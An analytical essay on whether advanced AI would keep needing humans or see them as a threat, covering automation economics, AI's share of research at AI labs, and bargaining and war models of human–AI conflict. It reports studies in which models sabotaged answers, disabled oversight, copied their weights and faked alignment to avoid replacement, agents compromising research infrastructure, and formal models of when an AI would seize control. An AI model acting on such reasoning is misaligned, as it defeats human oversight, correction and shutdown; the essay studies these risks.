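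It also doesn't cover jobs that people reserve for humans, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and show that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. But these jobs exist because people want a human to do them, so an AI without that preference would have no reason to keep humans in them.

Even if AI could do every task with a finite amount of computing, it could replace people only if there were enough computing for all the tasks. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. On these figures, today's computers match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, far too few to replace the world's workers. The comparison is very rough, however, because, as Korinek and Suh point out, a basic computer does a sum in one operation,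 while a brain probably needs the equivalent of billions.

Physical work may need the most computing to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is named after the observation that seeing, moving and handling objects are easy for people but very demanding for machines. It concludes that people could keep doing physical bottleneck tasks for a long time. The note presents this as a correction to Restrepo, claiming he assumes that every task needs the same amount of computing, but his model already lets the amount vary. The note differs from his model in allowing that physical work might need an infinite amount of computing, or that computing might stop growing. People keep the work forever only in those cases.

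Mohseni names two developments that would end AI's dependence on people. One is AI that can do all the work humans do. The other is robots that close the supply chain for computing, for which he cites *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a 2023 survey by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek. In a closed supply chain, robots would mine the materials, make the chips, build and run the power stations, and build and repair more robots. Most human jobs are not part of this chain, so robots could close it while many of those jobs remained. But the chain would not be closed if even one essential step could be done only by people.

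### AI research in late 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measures AI's part in its own research on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI that "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

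At AL4 a person still sets the task and supervises the work, so this doesn't mean that 26 per cent of the research would continue without people. Anthropic also made the estimate itself, from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. When Anthropic surveyed its own staff for an earlier risk report, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

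METR later examined research inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was making as much progress in one year as it had previously made in about two. The speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, and progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these could soon matter more. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

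Some Anthropic employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Overall progress may still have only doubled, since researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments or deciding what to try. Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled what a researcher could produce, but that eight times as much code doesn't imply eight times as much research.

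OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) indicates more directly how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, still need help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure could overstate the need for help, because a single small correction counts as an intervention. But it also leaves out failed tasks, and even a task without interventions began with a person's request. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, but high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what they wrote, and people still set the research priorities.

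According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an October 2026 Anthropic report on its own workforce found that interactive agents worked six times as many hours as the staff directing them, but waited for human input during about 80 per cent of their session time. The waiting could mean that the agents need human judgement, or only that the company requires them to ask for it. Either way, the company has a strong incentive to reduce it.

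The work that remains with people can become more valuable as AI speeds up the work around it. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that the company also tripled in size in a year, although juniors fell from 27 to 9 per cent of its new technical staff. This resembles the early part of Korinek and Suh's model, in which automation makes the remaining human work worth more, so it is weak evidence that people will stay necessary.

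Some evidence also supports Acemoglu and Restrepo's idea that new human tasks keep appearing. The share of interactive sessions at Anthropic spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. But machines are already taking over some of this new work. OpenAI's agents start subagents. At Anthropic, an automated system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review and passes only about 50 of them to people.

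Outside the AI companies, firms have mostly reduced hiring instead of dismissing people. In November 2026 Anthropic published interviews with 58 of its customers. According to Head Topics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, employees had lost their jobs to automation at only two of them. About two thirds said they had hired less because of AI, and ten said they had hired more. One AI company's customers are not a representative sample of employers, and their need for workers may differ from an AI's.

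### Teams of people and AI

People still contribute to a task if a person and an AI together do better at it than the AI alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. These experiments predate agents that can work alone for hours.

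The interventions that OpenAI counted in 2026 suggest that people still contribute to AI research. But the company doesn't compare those tasks with the same tasks done by agents alone, and some of them might have succeeded without help.

If the pattern in the older experiments still holds, people's help will stop improving the AI's work on each task once the AI is clearly better at it than they are. People could then be useful to the AI only by doing separate work, as in Smith's example of the doctor.

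### Chips, power and physical work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an AI that could, given enough computing, design and develop its own successor without people, but says "We are not there yet". Such an AI would be independent in research, but people would still be making the chips and supplying the power. The Decoder notes that Anthropic lists shortages of energy and chips among the things that could stall AI's progress, although the company considers a stall unlikely.

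AI can help design a chip, but making one takes factories, specialised machines, very pure chemicals and technicians who keep everything running. Power stations and grids need repair crews. An AI without people would need robots to do all this work. A company can copy an improved program to a million computers in a day, but better software alone would not provide the robots, because each one has to be manufactured.

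A small experiment shows how AI can advance faster in software than in physical work. In Project Fetch, Anthropic had teams of employees program a robot dog to retrieve a beach ball. The company later had Claude Opus 4.7 do the programming alone, but had to leave out the step of operating the dog with a handheld controller. Programming robots is part of what AI would have to do to replace human physical labor, but people still have to build, charge and repair the robots. If control software is the main limit on robots, however, physical work could become replaceable sooner than the present state of robotics suggests.

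Legal standing depends on what people allow, so AI could gain it quickly or never. People can also withdraw permission for an AI to operate. When OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training, then restored the service with more restrictions. But permission matters only while people can enforce it. An AI that could run and defend its own data centres would not need anyone to recognise its ownership of them.

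### How to tell that independence is approaching

AI is becoming independent of people fastest in coding and in carrying out research tasks that people have defined, and more slowly in choosing what to research. Chipmaking will probably take the longest to automate fully, because it depends on a long industrial supply chain as well as physical skill. People also do physical work to supply power and maintain hardware, although running a power station may be easier to automate than making a chip.

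Mohseni recommends monitoring both what AI systems can do and how much of the labour, chips and power they need still requires humans. Anthropic's 26 per cent is useful for tracking research, but an average can rise for years while AI still depends on people for one essential step. Wages could be misleading. In Korinek and Suh's model, they can be near their peak shortly before they collapse, and they can also collapse and recover while people remain essential. Restrepo finds that if machines take over each task as soon as they learn it, the people who do the last essential task in their field earn a premium right up until machines take over that task too.

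Comparing the cost of using people with the cost of using machines at each essential step in making and running AI systems would be more informative, because it would show whether AI could replace people "cheaply", as step 2 requires. One could also estimate how long AI systems could keep running and replacing their worn-out parts if everyone stopped helping. An increase from weeks to decades would show that AI systems were getting closer to independence, even if they had become no better at mathematics. A chip factory that ran for a year without staff, using supplies made without human help, would be much stronger evidence than another rise in the share of research that Claude leads.

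## Humans as a source of harm to an AI

Step 3 of the argument is that people could still harm an AI that no longer needed them. This harm could take several forms, and an AI would have to deal with each differently.

People can switch an AI off or retrain it. An AI that is off achieves nothing, and retraining is about as bad for its current goals, because the retrained system would pursue different ones. Salib and Goldstein add that forcing a running AI to serve its owner's goals would frustrate its own goals nearly as reliably.

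People can also build a rival AI, which might compete with the first AI for chips and electricity or help people attack it.

Finally, people use resources the AI wants, such as land and energy. This leaves less for the AI, though it isn't an attack, and people can't stop doing it the way they could stop attacking. They could promise to leave the off switch alone, and an AI that believed them would have less to fear, but they would still need land and energy to produce food.

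### Why owners would replace an AI

An AI can face the threat of shutdown even if people aren't afraid of it. Salib and Goldstein argue that a company would want to replace even a partly misaligned system for ordinary commercial reasons. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent is worth much more to the owner. The owner would switch even if the first AI was profitable and had never hurt anyone. Like the workers in step 2, the AI is useful but loses its place to a better substitute.

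Since the AI can't achieve its goals after being replaced, it has a reason to resist. Resistance would alarm the owner and perhaps the government, who would then try harder to shut it down. But the owner has to notice the misalignment before deciding to replace the AI. An AI with a 40 per cent overlap that appeared to have 80 per cent would be safe from replacement for a while, so it would usually gain more from hiding its goals than from fighting over them.

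According to Salib and Goldstein, experimenters in two studies from late 2024, one by Alexander Meinke and colleagues and one by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Models responded by slipping subtle mistakes into their answers, trying to disable their oversight, and copying what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server.

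The evidence that existing AIs already "actively resist human attempts to change their goals" is weaker than Salib and Goldstein's conclusion suggests. In Meinke's study, models schemed when doing so served objectives they had been given in the test. This shows that a model can recognize that replacement would defeat an objective and act on that, but not that it would object to replacement without such an objective. Greenblatt's study is more worrying in one respect, because it found that models may conceal their goals during safety evaluations and appear aligned only while being tested. Both studies used staged situations and models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to how often a current model would resist.

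### Useless but dangerous

Whether people are useful to an AI and whether they can harm it are separate questions, which gives four possible situations.

| | People can harm the AI | People cannot harm the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **People are useful** | It has reasons to pay them and to avoid provoking them | It can trade with them or force them to work |
| **People are useless** | It gains only from ending the danger | It has nothing to gain from them or fear from them |

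People can now both benefit AI and harm it. Hume's defenceless creatures could be useful but could do no harm. If people could do neither, an AI would have no reason to act against them unless it wanted their resources. The five-step argument works only if people can still harm an AI and have nothing to offer it except an end to that harm.

People would probably be able to damage an AI's equipment for some time after it had stopped needing them to run it, because destroying things is generally easier than making them. A power station takes years to build, and a saboteur could wreck it in an afternoon. If people instead became harmless before they became useless, there would be no period when the AI no longer needed them but still had reason to fear them.

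It is harder to say how long this would last. Mohseni assumes that as the AI grows, the harm people can do shrinks relative to its output, which is the same problem the baker has with the supermarket chain.

The assumption holds for damage of a fixed size, but an off switch that works on every copy of an AI destroys all of its output, however large that output has become. The assumption therefore depends on whether people's controls grow along with the AI. An AI of any size would escape the switch if it ran on hardware its owner didn't know about.

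Of the ways humans could harm an AI, building a rival may remain possible the longest. A rival built with the latest technology could be as capable as the existing AI, so this danger doesn't automatically shrink as the existing AI improves. People would need chips, electricity and enough time to catch up. An AI with a long lead could deny them any of these, perhaps by controlling a few factories.

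Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes a "Goldilocks zone" of ability in which an AI is strong enough to overpower people but can still gain from their labour or lose from their interference. He thinks AI would probably pass through this zone if it improved gradually. But he takes seriously the possibility that the zone doesn't exist, because any AI able to overpower humanity might already have nothing to gain or fear from people. He adds that an AI might control people only while it was in the zone and then leave them alone, particularly if its goals were modest.

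### Threats that deter and threats that provoke

People's ability to harm an AI can lead it to behave well or to attack them. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) shows how both can happen, using a simple model of an AI that produces one unit of what it wants in every period. The AI values each period's output at 99 per cent of the previous period's, and people have a fixed chance of shutting it down in each period. It can accept this risk, or it can seize control, which brings a one-time loss but makes it permanently safe from shutdown.

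With γ for the AI's discount factor (here 0.99), *p* for the chance of shutdown per period and *C* for the cost of seizing control, the two options are worth

- cooperating: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))
- seizing control: γ / (1 − γ) − *C*

If the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per period, cooperating is worth about 50 units and seizing control is worth 99 minus the cost. The AI therefore attacks if the cost is below about 49 units. If people never shut it down, cooperating is worth 100 and the AI has no reason to attack even if seizing control costs nothing, because it would still lose the output of the period it spent attacking.

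Saklakov assumes that an AI's attempt to seize control always succeeds. The model is more informative if attempts can fail. Suppose the only downside of an attempt is that the AI is shut down at once if it fails. The minimum chance of success that makes an attempt worthwhile for the AI then depends heavily on how often people shut AIs down anyway.

| Chance of shutdown per period if it cooperates | Value of cooperating | Chance of success needed to attack |
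|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |

An AI that expects to be left alone if it behaves would attack only if it was nearly certain to win, but one that expects its owner to replace it soon in any case would attack even if it would probably lose. The owner's power to shut an AI down can therefore deter an attack or provoke one, depending on whether good behaviour makes shutdown less likely. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point about punishment, which they think would do little to deter AIs that already expect people to turn them off.

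This suggests that people should reserve shutdown for AIs that misbehave. But a company that kept every well-behaved system running would have to keep some that were only pretending, and could not replace a mediocre system with a better one. The company would also struggle to convince an AI that it would stick to this policy.

The AI's own aims matter as well. An AI whose aims counted against lying or killing would need better odds than those in the table, or a plan that avoided both. An AI that cared only about the next hour would have little use for a takeover that took a year. These considerations stop mattering only if an AI could take over easily and in many different ways. It would then risk almost nothing by trying and could choose the method it minded least, so even a slight preference for being in control would be enough reason to try. Arguments that takeover is the obvious choice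 for almost any AI usually assume the AI has that much power.

Saklakov also argues that people who understood that an AI would lose nothing by seizing control would shut it down first, so no peaceful arrangement could be stable. That conclusion depends on his model's assumptions that the AI can only submit or take over and that neither side can offer the other anything.

### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

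Most conflicts of interest end in a settlement because fighting harms both sides. Goldstein examines whether this would be true of people and AIs in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He uses a political science model of war, based on work by James Fearon and Robert Powell, in which two sides divide resources by agreement or by fighting.

Suppose the stock is worth 100, and war destroys 20 per cent of it and leaves the remaining 80 to the winner. If each side is equally likely to win, each can expect 40 from fighting. Both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each more than 40, and such splits exist because peace preserves the 20 that war would destroy. In this model, rational opponents fight only if something stops them from reaching such a deal or relying on it.

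One obstacle to a deal is disagreement about who would win a war. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20 and leave 80 for the winner. If the AI thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it expects 64 from war and won't accept less. If people think they have a 50 per cent chance, they expect 40 and won't accept less than that. These demands add up to 104, so no split of 100 can satisfy both. With a fifth of the resources lost to war, a deal is impossible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 per cent.

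Goldstein gives several reasons to expect disagreements of this size. Test scores don't translate into chances of winning a war, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. People can't read an AI's plans from its internal workings. Some people may refuse to believe that an AI could be anything but an obedient tool, and so would put their own chance of victory at 100 per cent and see nothing to negotiate. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff. An AI might exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it so that people saw no need to stop it.

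The other obstacle is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even if both sides know exactly how strong they are. Suppose everyone expects the AI to improve until it would win 95 per cent of the time. The AI could then expect 76 from a war, so people could get at most 24 from any peaceful split. They can expect 40 by fighting now, while the odds are still even.

The AI could try to compensate people in advance. Suppose the two sides are dividing an income of 100 a year, a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it, and the AI needs one year to reach its full strength. If the AI gave people the whole 100 in the first year, they would be 60 ahead of what they could expect from fighting. In each later year they could count on at most 24, which is 16 less than they could expect from fighting, so they would lose the whole gain before the end of the fourth of those years. The AI could promise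 them more than 24 a year, and both sides might be better off if it kept that promise, but nobody could force it to do so once it had reached its full strength.

People might prefer to attack an AI early. An AI that foresaw this might strike first, although it would rather have waited until it was stronger. This could happen even if neither side hated the other or misjudged its chances. Goldstein compares this with Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and with the theory that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from gaining on it.

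The speed of the change matters a lot. In the example, each percentage point that the AI adds to its chance of winning lowers the most people can hope for by only 0.8. If its strength grew by a point a year, small concessions could offset each year's change, and Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational opponents can often bargain their way through gradual shifts. Goldstein worries more about sudden shifts, which might happen if abilities appear unexpectedly during training or if AI systems improve themselves.

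His most direct remedy is to limit how fast AI improves, but the two sides might then dispute the limit. An AI that accepted an off switch, or agreed not to improve itself, would be accepting a weaker position in every later negotiation. Fearon found the same difficulty in disputes over strategically valuable territory, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, where whichever side got the land would also gain an advantage in the next war. A compromise on the off switch is hard to design because even a switch that works only sometimes would shift some power.

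If fighting started, it could be hard to contain. Human armies often hold back because each side recognises the same limits, such as a river, a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein doubts that such limits would work between people and AIs. An AI may have no civilians for people to spare in return for their own, and its data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. In his example, two sides choose between limited and total war. Both do best if both hold back, but with the payoffs he gives, each should do so only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

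His analysis applies to AIs whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's. He says it doesn't apply when one side is vastly stronger, as when humans step on ant-hills, because the stronger side then loses almost nothing by fighting. His analysis places the danger earlier than the five-step argument does, because people and an AI could go to war over a coming shift in power while each was still useful to the other, well before step 4. Trade would make such a war less likely by giving both sides more to lose, but it wouldn't solve the commitment problem if both sides expected the trade to end.

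### Does danger lead to removal?

An AI that regarded people as a danger would want to end the danger, which is a narrower aim than getting rid of people. Bales examines a similar distinction between AI gaining power and humans losing it. He adopts the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's definition of power as, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal. One party can gain this kind of power without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and her patients can also do more than before. Power over other people, however, requires somebody to be subject to it.

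An AI might want power over people to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. But Bales points out that it might only need to keep people away from a small number of dangerous technologies, much as governments already do with their citizens. People could then lose all influence over the direction of civilisation and still have homes, friends and satisfying work. This would be a serious loss, though very different from extinction.

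Force might not be the best way to achieve even this. People would probably retaliate, with the help of whatever AIs they still controlled. If several powerful AIs were competing, people could side with some against others. An AI might then find it safer to trade with people, so that they had something to lose by attacking it. Bales also imagines people with weapons so destructive, and so well protected against a first strike, that conquering Earth wouldn't be worth the risk. The AIs might then take the rest of the galaxy and leave Earth alone.

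An AI that had already taken control would have even less to gain from killing people. If people no longer had access to chip factories, data centres or weapons, most of the danger they posed to the AI would already be gone. Killing them would remove only the remaining danger, and a failed attempt could provoke the survivors into doing whatever damage they still could. The AI might also have aims that gave it reasons not to kill people.

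The danger humans pose to an AI would by itself lead it to kill them only if it judged that killing them would take fewer resources than containing them, or if it cared about extremely small risks to its goals. Bales thinks an AI might treat even minor human interference as a threat if its goals covered vast stretches of space and time and it tried to achieve them as fully as possible. He leaves open whether AIs will have such goals, and he doubts that they will seek power without limit.

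But an AI with goals like that would also have Bostrom's other motive, the desire for the resources people use, which doesn't depend on a Goldilocks zone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario of this kind. Some humans help a group of AIs win a war. The AIs then rule the survivors and build enough robots to run an economy without them, which the survivors have too little power to notice. Long after people have stopped being a threat, the AIs harvest the biosphere, humans included, as fuel and building material for new AI systems.

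## A bargaining model of how the relationship changes

Trade theory, the automation models and the theory of war each describe one part of the relationship between people and AI. Mohseni's November 2026 preprint combines these parts in one bargaining game, in which people can be useful to an AI, harm it, or matter to it for their own sake. The game shows how far any one of these could make up for the lack of the others. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply, but the model is small enough to check by hand.

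### The two sides and what they want

People and AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is

- 1 − e^(−*sx*)

where *s* is how productive the resources are in human hands. The payoff climbs quickly and then levels off, so the first tenth of the resources matters far more to people than the last. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, which gives a payoff of about 0.632. This is their no-interaction baseline.

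AI raises *s*. If it makes resources ten times as productive for people, a share of 0.1 is enough to bring them back to 0.632. In general, they need a share of 1/*s* to be as well off as before.

The AI's output towards its own goal depends on whether people have enough to keep supplying what it uses. Let *m* be the smallest share that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure. The AI's output is then

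- κ(1 − *x*) if people get at least *m*
- θκ(1 − *x*) if they get less

Here κ is the AI's capability, meaning the output it gets from each unit of resources, and θ is its independence. An AI with θ = 0 produces nothing without people, and one with θ = 1 loses nothing by doing without them. The AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own output and people's payoff:

- (1 − α) × output + α × people's payoff

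The weight α measures alignment in the narrow sense of how much the AI cares about people. An AI with α = 0 gives people resources only in return for something.

Three more numbers describe the bargaining. If the talks fail, people lose a fraction δ of their baseline payoff, and the AI loses a fraction γ of its full output. (In Saklakov's model γ was the AI's discount factor.) The AI's bargaining power, *p*, runs from 0 to 1 and covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit itself. The two sides settle on the share that maximises

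- (people's gain)^(1 − *p*) × (the AI's gain)^*p*

with each side counting its gain from its disagreement point. The formula extends one that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Both gains count equally when *p* is 0.5. As *p* approaches 1, the AI gets the best terms that people would still accept.

### How long exchange can protect people

Suppose the AI doesn't care about people and a breakdown itself would do it no harm. With all the resources and no people, it would produce θκ. If it leaves people a share *x* large enough for them to work, it produces κ(1 − *x*). It therefore gains from the deal only if *x* is smaller than 1 − θ, and people gain only if *x* is larger than 1/*s*. A deal that benefits both sides exists only while the AI's independence, θ, is below 1 minus the share people need to reach their baseline or the share they need to keep working, whichever is larger.

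With *s* = 10 and *m* = 0.05, the limit is an independence of 0.9. At 0.8, the AI would be willing to leave people up to 20 per cent of the resources, which is more than the 10 per cent they need. At 0.95, it would leave them at most 5 per cent, and no argument about the value of their work could persuade an uncaring AI to leave more.

Capability cancels out of this condition because it multiplies the AI's output with people and its output without them by the same factor. An AI that became a thousand times more capable but stayed just as dependent would be willing to give up the same share as before. In this part of the model, capability is dangerous only if it also makes the AI more independent. Mohseni assumes that it does and doesn't try to derive it, so the conclusion depends more on the evidence about chip factories, robots and research agents than on any of the theorems.

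The limit also rises as AI makes people's resources more productive. An AI with an independence of 0.99 could still benefit people if it made their resources more than a hundred times as productive and they could go on working with less than 1 per cent of the total. Productivity might rise fast enough to keep people benefiting for a long time, but the increase required grows steeply as independence approaches 1, and at full independence no increase is enough. In the larger of the two examples based on Restrepo's model, the economy was 99.998 per cent independent of the worker, so people's resources would have to become more than 50,000 times as productive.

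This model is consistent with comparative advantage. If people are worth hiring for anything, θ is below 1, but what they add may still be worth less than the share they need. At θ = 0.95, people would be adding a twentieth of everything the AI produced. That is a very large contribution, but it would cover only half of what they need.

The losses that people can impose on the AI raise the limit. If the AI would lose a fraction γ of its full output in a breakdown, it is willing to leave people a share of up to 1 − θ + γ. With an independence of 0.95, a γ of 0.08 raises the most it would leave them from 5 to 13 per cent. With full independence, γ alone would have to exceed 0.1. The AI would then be giving people a share to keep the peace and would prefer that they didn't exist, so Mohseni doesn't count this as a mutualism even if people benefit from it.

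Damage of a fixed size matters less as the AI becomes more capable. If people can destroy 15 units of output, γ is 0.15 at a capability of 100 and 0.015 at a capability of 1,000. An off switch that stops every copy would keep γ high however capable the AI became.

### Strong bargaining power

Two sides may not reach a deal that benefits them both, even when one exists. The baker accepted 2,000 euros a month, although the baker could have held out for 4,000 and the supermarket would have paid more. In the model, an uncaring AI with almost all the bargaining power leaves people with the larger of their disagreement payoff and the payoff from the minimum share that keeps them working.

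Suppose people would lose half their baseline if the talks failed. Their disagreement payoff is then 0.316, and a minimum share of 0.05 gives them 0.393, which is 62 per cent of what they had before AI. This holds even if the AI can produce nothing without them. Similarly, an employer that depends completely on its workers can still pay them only enough to keep them turning up, if they have nowhere else to go.

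The same formula covers less extreme cases. The table shows how much bargaining power the AI would need to push people below their baseline, with *s* = 10 and *m* = 0.05 as before.

| Independence | If a breakdown costs people 20% of their baseline | If it costs them 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 or more | none | none |

A good fallback can protect people against a skilled negotiator for as long as the AI needs them. If they would lose nothing in a breakdown, they would never accept less than their baseline, however strong the AI's position. But if they would lose most of what they had, an AI that was 80 per cent independent could push them below the baseline with slightly less than half of the bargaining power.

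Mohseni illustrates this with a path on which AI makes people's resources three times as productive. AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise along the path, and so do people's losses from a breakdown. A deal that benefits both sides is possible until independence reaches 0.67, but the deal they would actually reach stops benefiting people at about 0.34. The numbers are invented, so they can't be used to predict when anything will happen, but the example shows that people could lose out while AI still depended on them for most of its output.

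The same gap appeared when Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. A deal that would benefit both sides without any care existed in 62 per cent of them, but the two sides reached one in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges of parameter values used.

Bargaining power is the least well-founded number in the model. It stands for every advantage that the disagreement points leave out, and nobody can measure it in advance. Mohseni assumes that it grows with the AI's capability. That is plausible for patience and for skill at working out what the other side will accept. It is less obvious for commitment, because difficulty changing terms can help a party hold its position. For example, a government that needs a two-thirds majority to change its terms may get a better deal than one that can change them quickly.

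### Competition among AIs

If several AIs wanted to work with people, they would have to outbid one another, which would weaken each AI's bargaining position. Mohseni works out how much this competition would help people when they can work with only one of the AIs. The AIs raise their bids until the winner is no better off than the losers. This happens when people's share reaches 1 − θ, which is the full value of their cooperation.

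At an independence of 0.8, competition between AIs could raise people's share to 20 per cent, twice what they need. That would fully solve the problem of bargaining power. But at 0.95 it could raise their share to only 5 per cent, and at full independence to nothing, however many AIs there were. Bidding sets the price of what people supply, but it can't make an AI want it. The AIs might also not bid against each other if they were copies of one model or run by the same developer.

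### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI is fully independent and people can't impose any costs on it, only care can keep people above their baseline. The amount needed follows from what the AI gives up. Leaving people a share of 0.1 costs it 0.1κ of output, which counts in its payoff with weight 1 − α. In return it gets people's payoff of 0.632, with weight α. It does better with people than without them only if α × 0.632 is greater than (1 − α) × 0.1κ, so

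- α must exceed 0.1κ / (0.1κ + 0.632)

This minimum applies however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it chooses the share it likes best, and α has to be somewhat higher for that share to reach 0.1.

| Capability (κ) | Minimum alignment under any bargaining | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
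| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

An AI with an alignment of 0.95 would keep people above their baseline at a capability of 10 but not at 1,000, even with exactly the same values. At the higher capability, it would give up a hundred times as much output for each unit of resources it left to people, and the weight it gave them would no longer make up for the loss. If this is right, a developer who tested a system's values and then made it more capable without changing them could not rely on the earlier test.

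In Mohseni's model, an AI's alignment counts for less if the AI cares about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as a satisfaction score, instead of welfare itself. If the score moves only half as much as welfare does, an AI with a nominal alignment of 0.97 bargains like one with 0.94. At a capability of 100 with full bargaining power, an alignment of 0.97 would be enough to protect people, but 0.94 would not.

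The minimum of 0.94 depends on the units used to measure the AI's output, so it can't be read as "94 per cent aligned". Counting the output in tens would turn a capability of 100 into 10 and lower the minimum to 0.61, even though the AI and its choices would be the same. Mohseni acknowledges this and relies only on the direction of change, which is the same in any units. Each time capability rises tenfold, the weight on people has to rise tenfold relative to the weight on the AI's own goal. Nobody can yet measure α in a real system, so a developer can't use the table to check whether a particular model would pass.

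The result also holds under two other formulas for predicting a bargain, one that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain and one that gives both sides equal gains. For AIs with an independence above 0.8, Mohseni found a median requirement of about 0.96 under both, compared with 0.97 under Nash's formula.

### Insatiable goals

All of this depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI's capability increases, an extra unit of resources must become more valuable to it, without limit, relative to what the same unit is worth to people at their baseline. In the model, people's payoff can never exceed 1, which is 58 per cent above their baseline, but the AI's output has no ceiling.

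The premise requires more than a goal that more resources always serve. Suppose an AI always wants more discoveries but values each additional one less, so that its payoff grows with the logarithm of its output. As it became more capable, it would already have more discoveries, so the next one would matter less to it. In the example with *s* = 10 and full bargaining power, the alignment it needed would level off at about 0.23 instead of approaching 1. The exact figure again depends on units, but the levelling-off doesn't. An AI that wanted a fixed number of discoveries would need hardly any alignment once it could get them easily.

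The premise is partly supported by instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any open-ended goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources. This suggests that an AI would want more resources, but it doesn't show that the AI would want the next unit more strongly as it became more capable, which Mohseni lists as a further assumption. The AI in the prime-number example would meet that assumption if it valued each new prime as much as the last. Whether training produces such goals is an empirical question that the model leaves open.

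Growth can also weaken the premise. If AI made people's resources more productive as fast as it became more capable itself, people would need an ever smaller share, and AI would never have to give up more to leave them that share. If *s* equals κ, the alignment needed under full AI bargaining power stays at about 0.73, whether both are 10 or 10,000. If κ is always ten times *s*, the alignment needed also stays constant, but at a higher level of about 0.96.

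Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce the amounts only up to a point. At a productivity of 10,000, everyone would have to live as well as before on a ten-thousandth of the resources. That sounds impossible if the resources are today's farmland, but much less demanding if they include the Sun's energy, nearly all of which people have never used. Which case is closer to the truth matters a good deal, but the model can't distinguish them because it has a single fixed stock of resources.

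In the parameter sweep, 42 per cent of the combinations required an alignment of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal rose with its capability, but none did without that premise. Dropping the premise did not change the exchange result, because an AI that gives no weight to people has no reason to leave them anything it has even a slight use for.

### The baseline and the fallback

The pre-AI baseline sets a fairly low standard. In the example, the arrangement would count as a mutualism even if people ended up with just over a tenth of the resources and the AI with the rest.

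The baseline may also understate what people would lose, because it stays fixed over time. Without AI, people would presumably have gone on inventing things. If this would have doubled the productivity of their resources, they would need a share of 0.2 to be as well off as without AI, and exchange would fail at an independence of 0.8 instead of 0.9. If civilisation would have declined without AI, the limit would be above 0.9.

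A more serious difficulty is that the AI's fallback conflicts with what people are assumed to keep after a breakdown. For most of the paper, Mohseni sets γ to zero, so a breakdown gives the AI what it would produce with all the resources. But people also keep part of their former payoff, which would take resources. Unless people keep nothing, the AI must have less than all the resources, and the model can represent that loss with γ.

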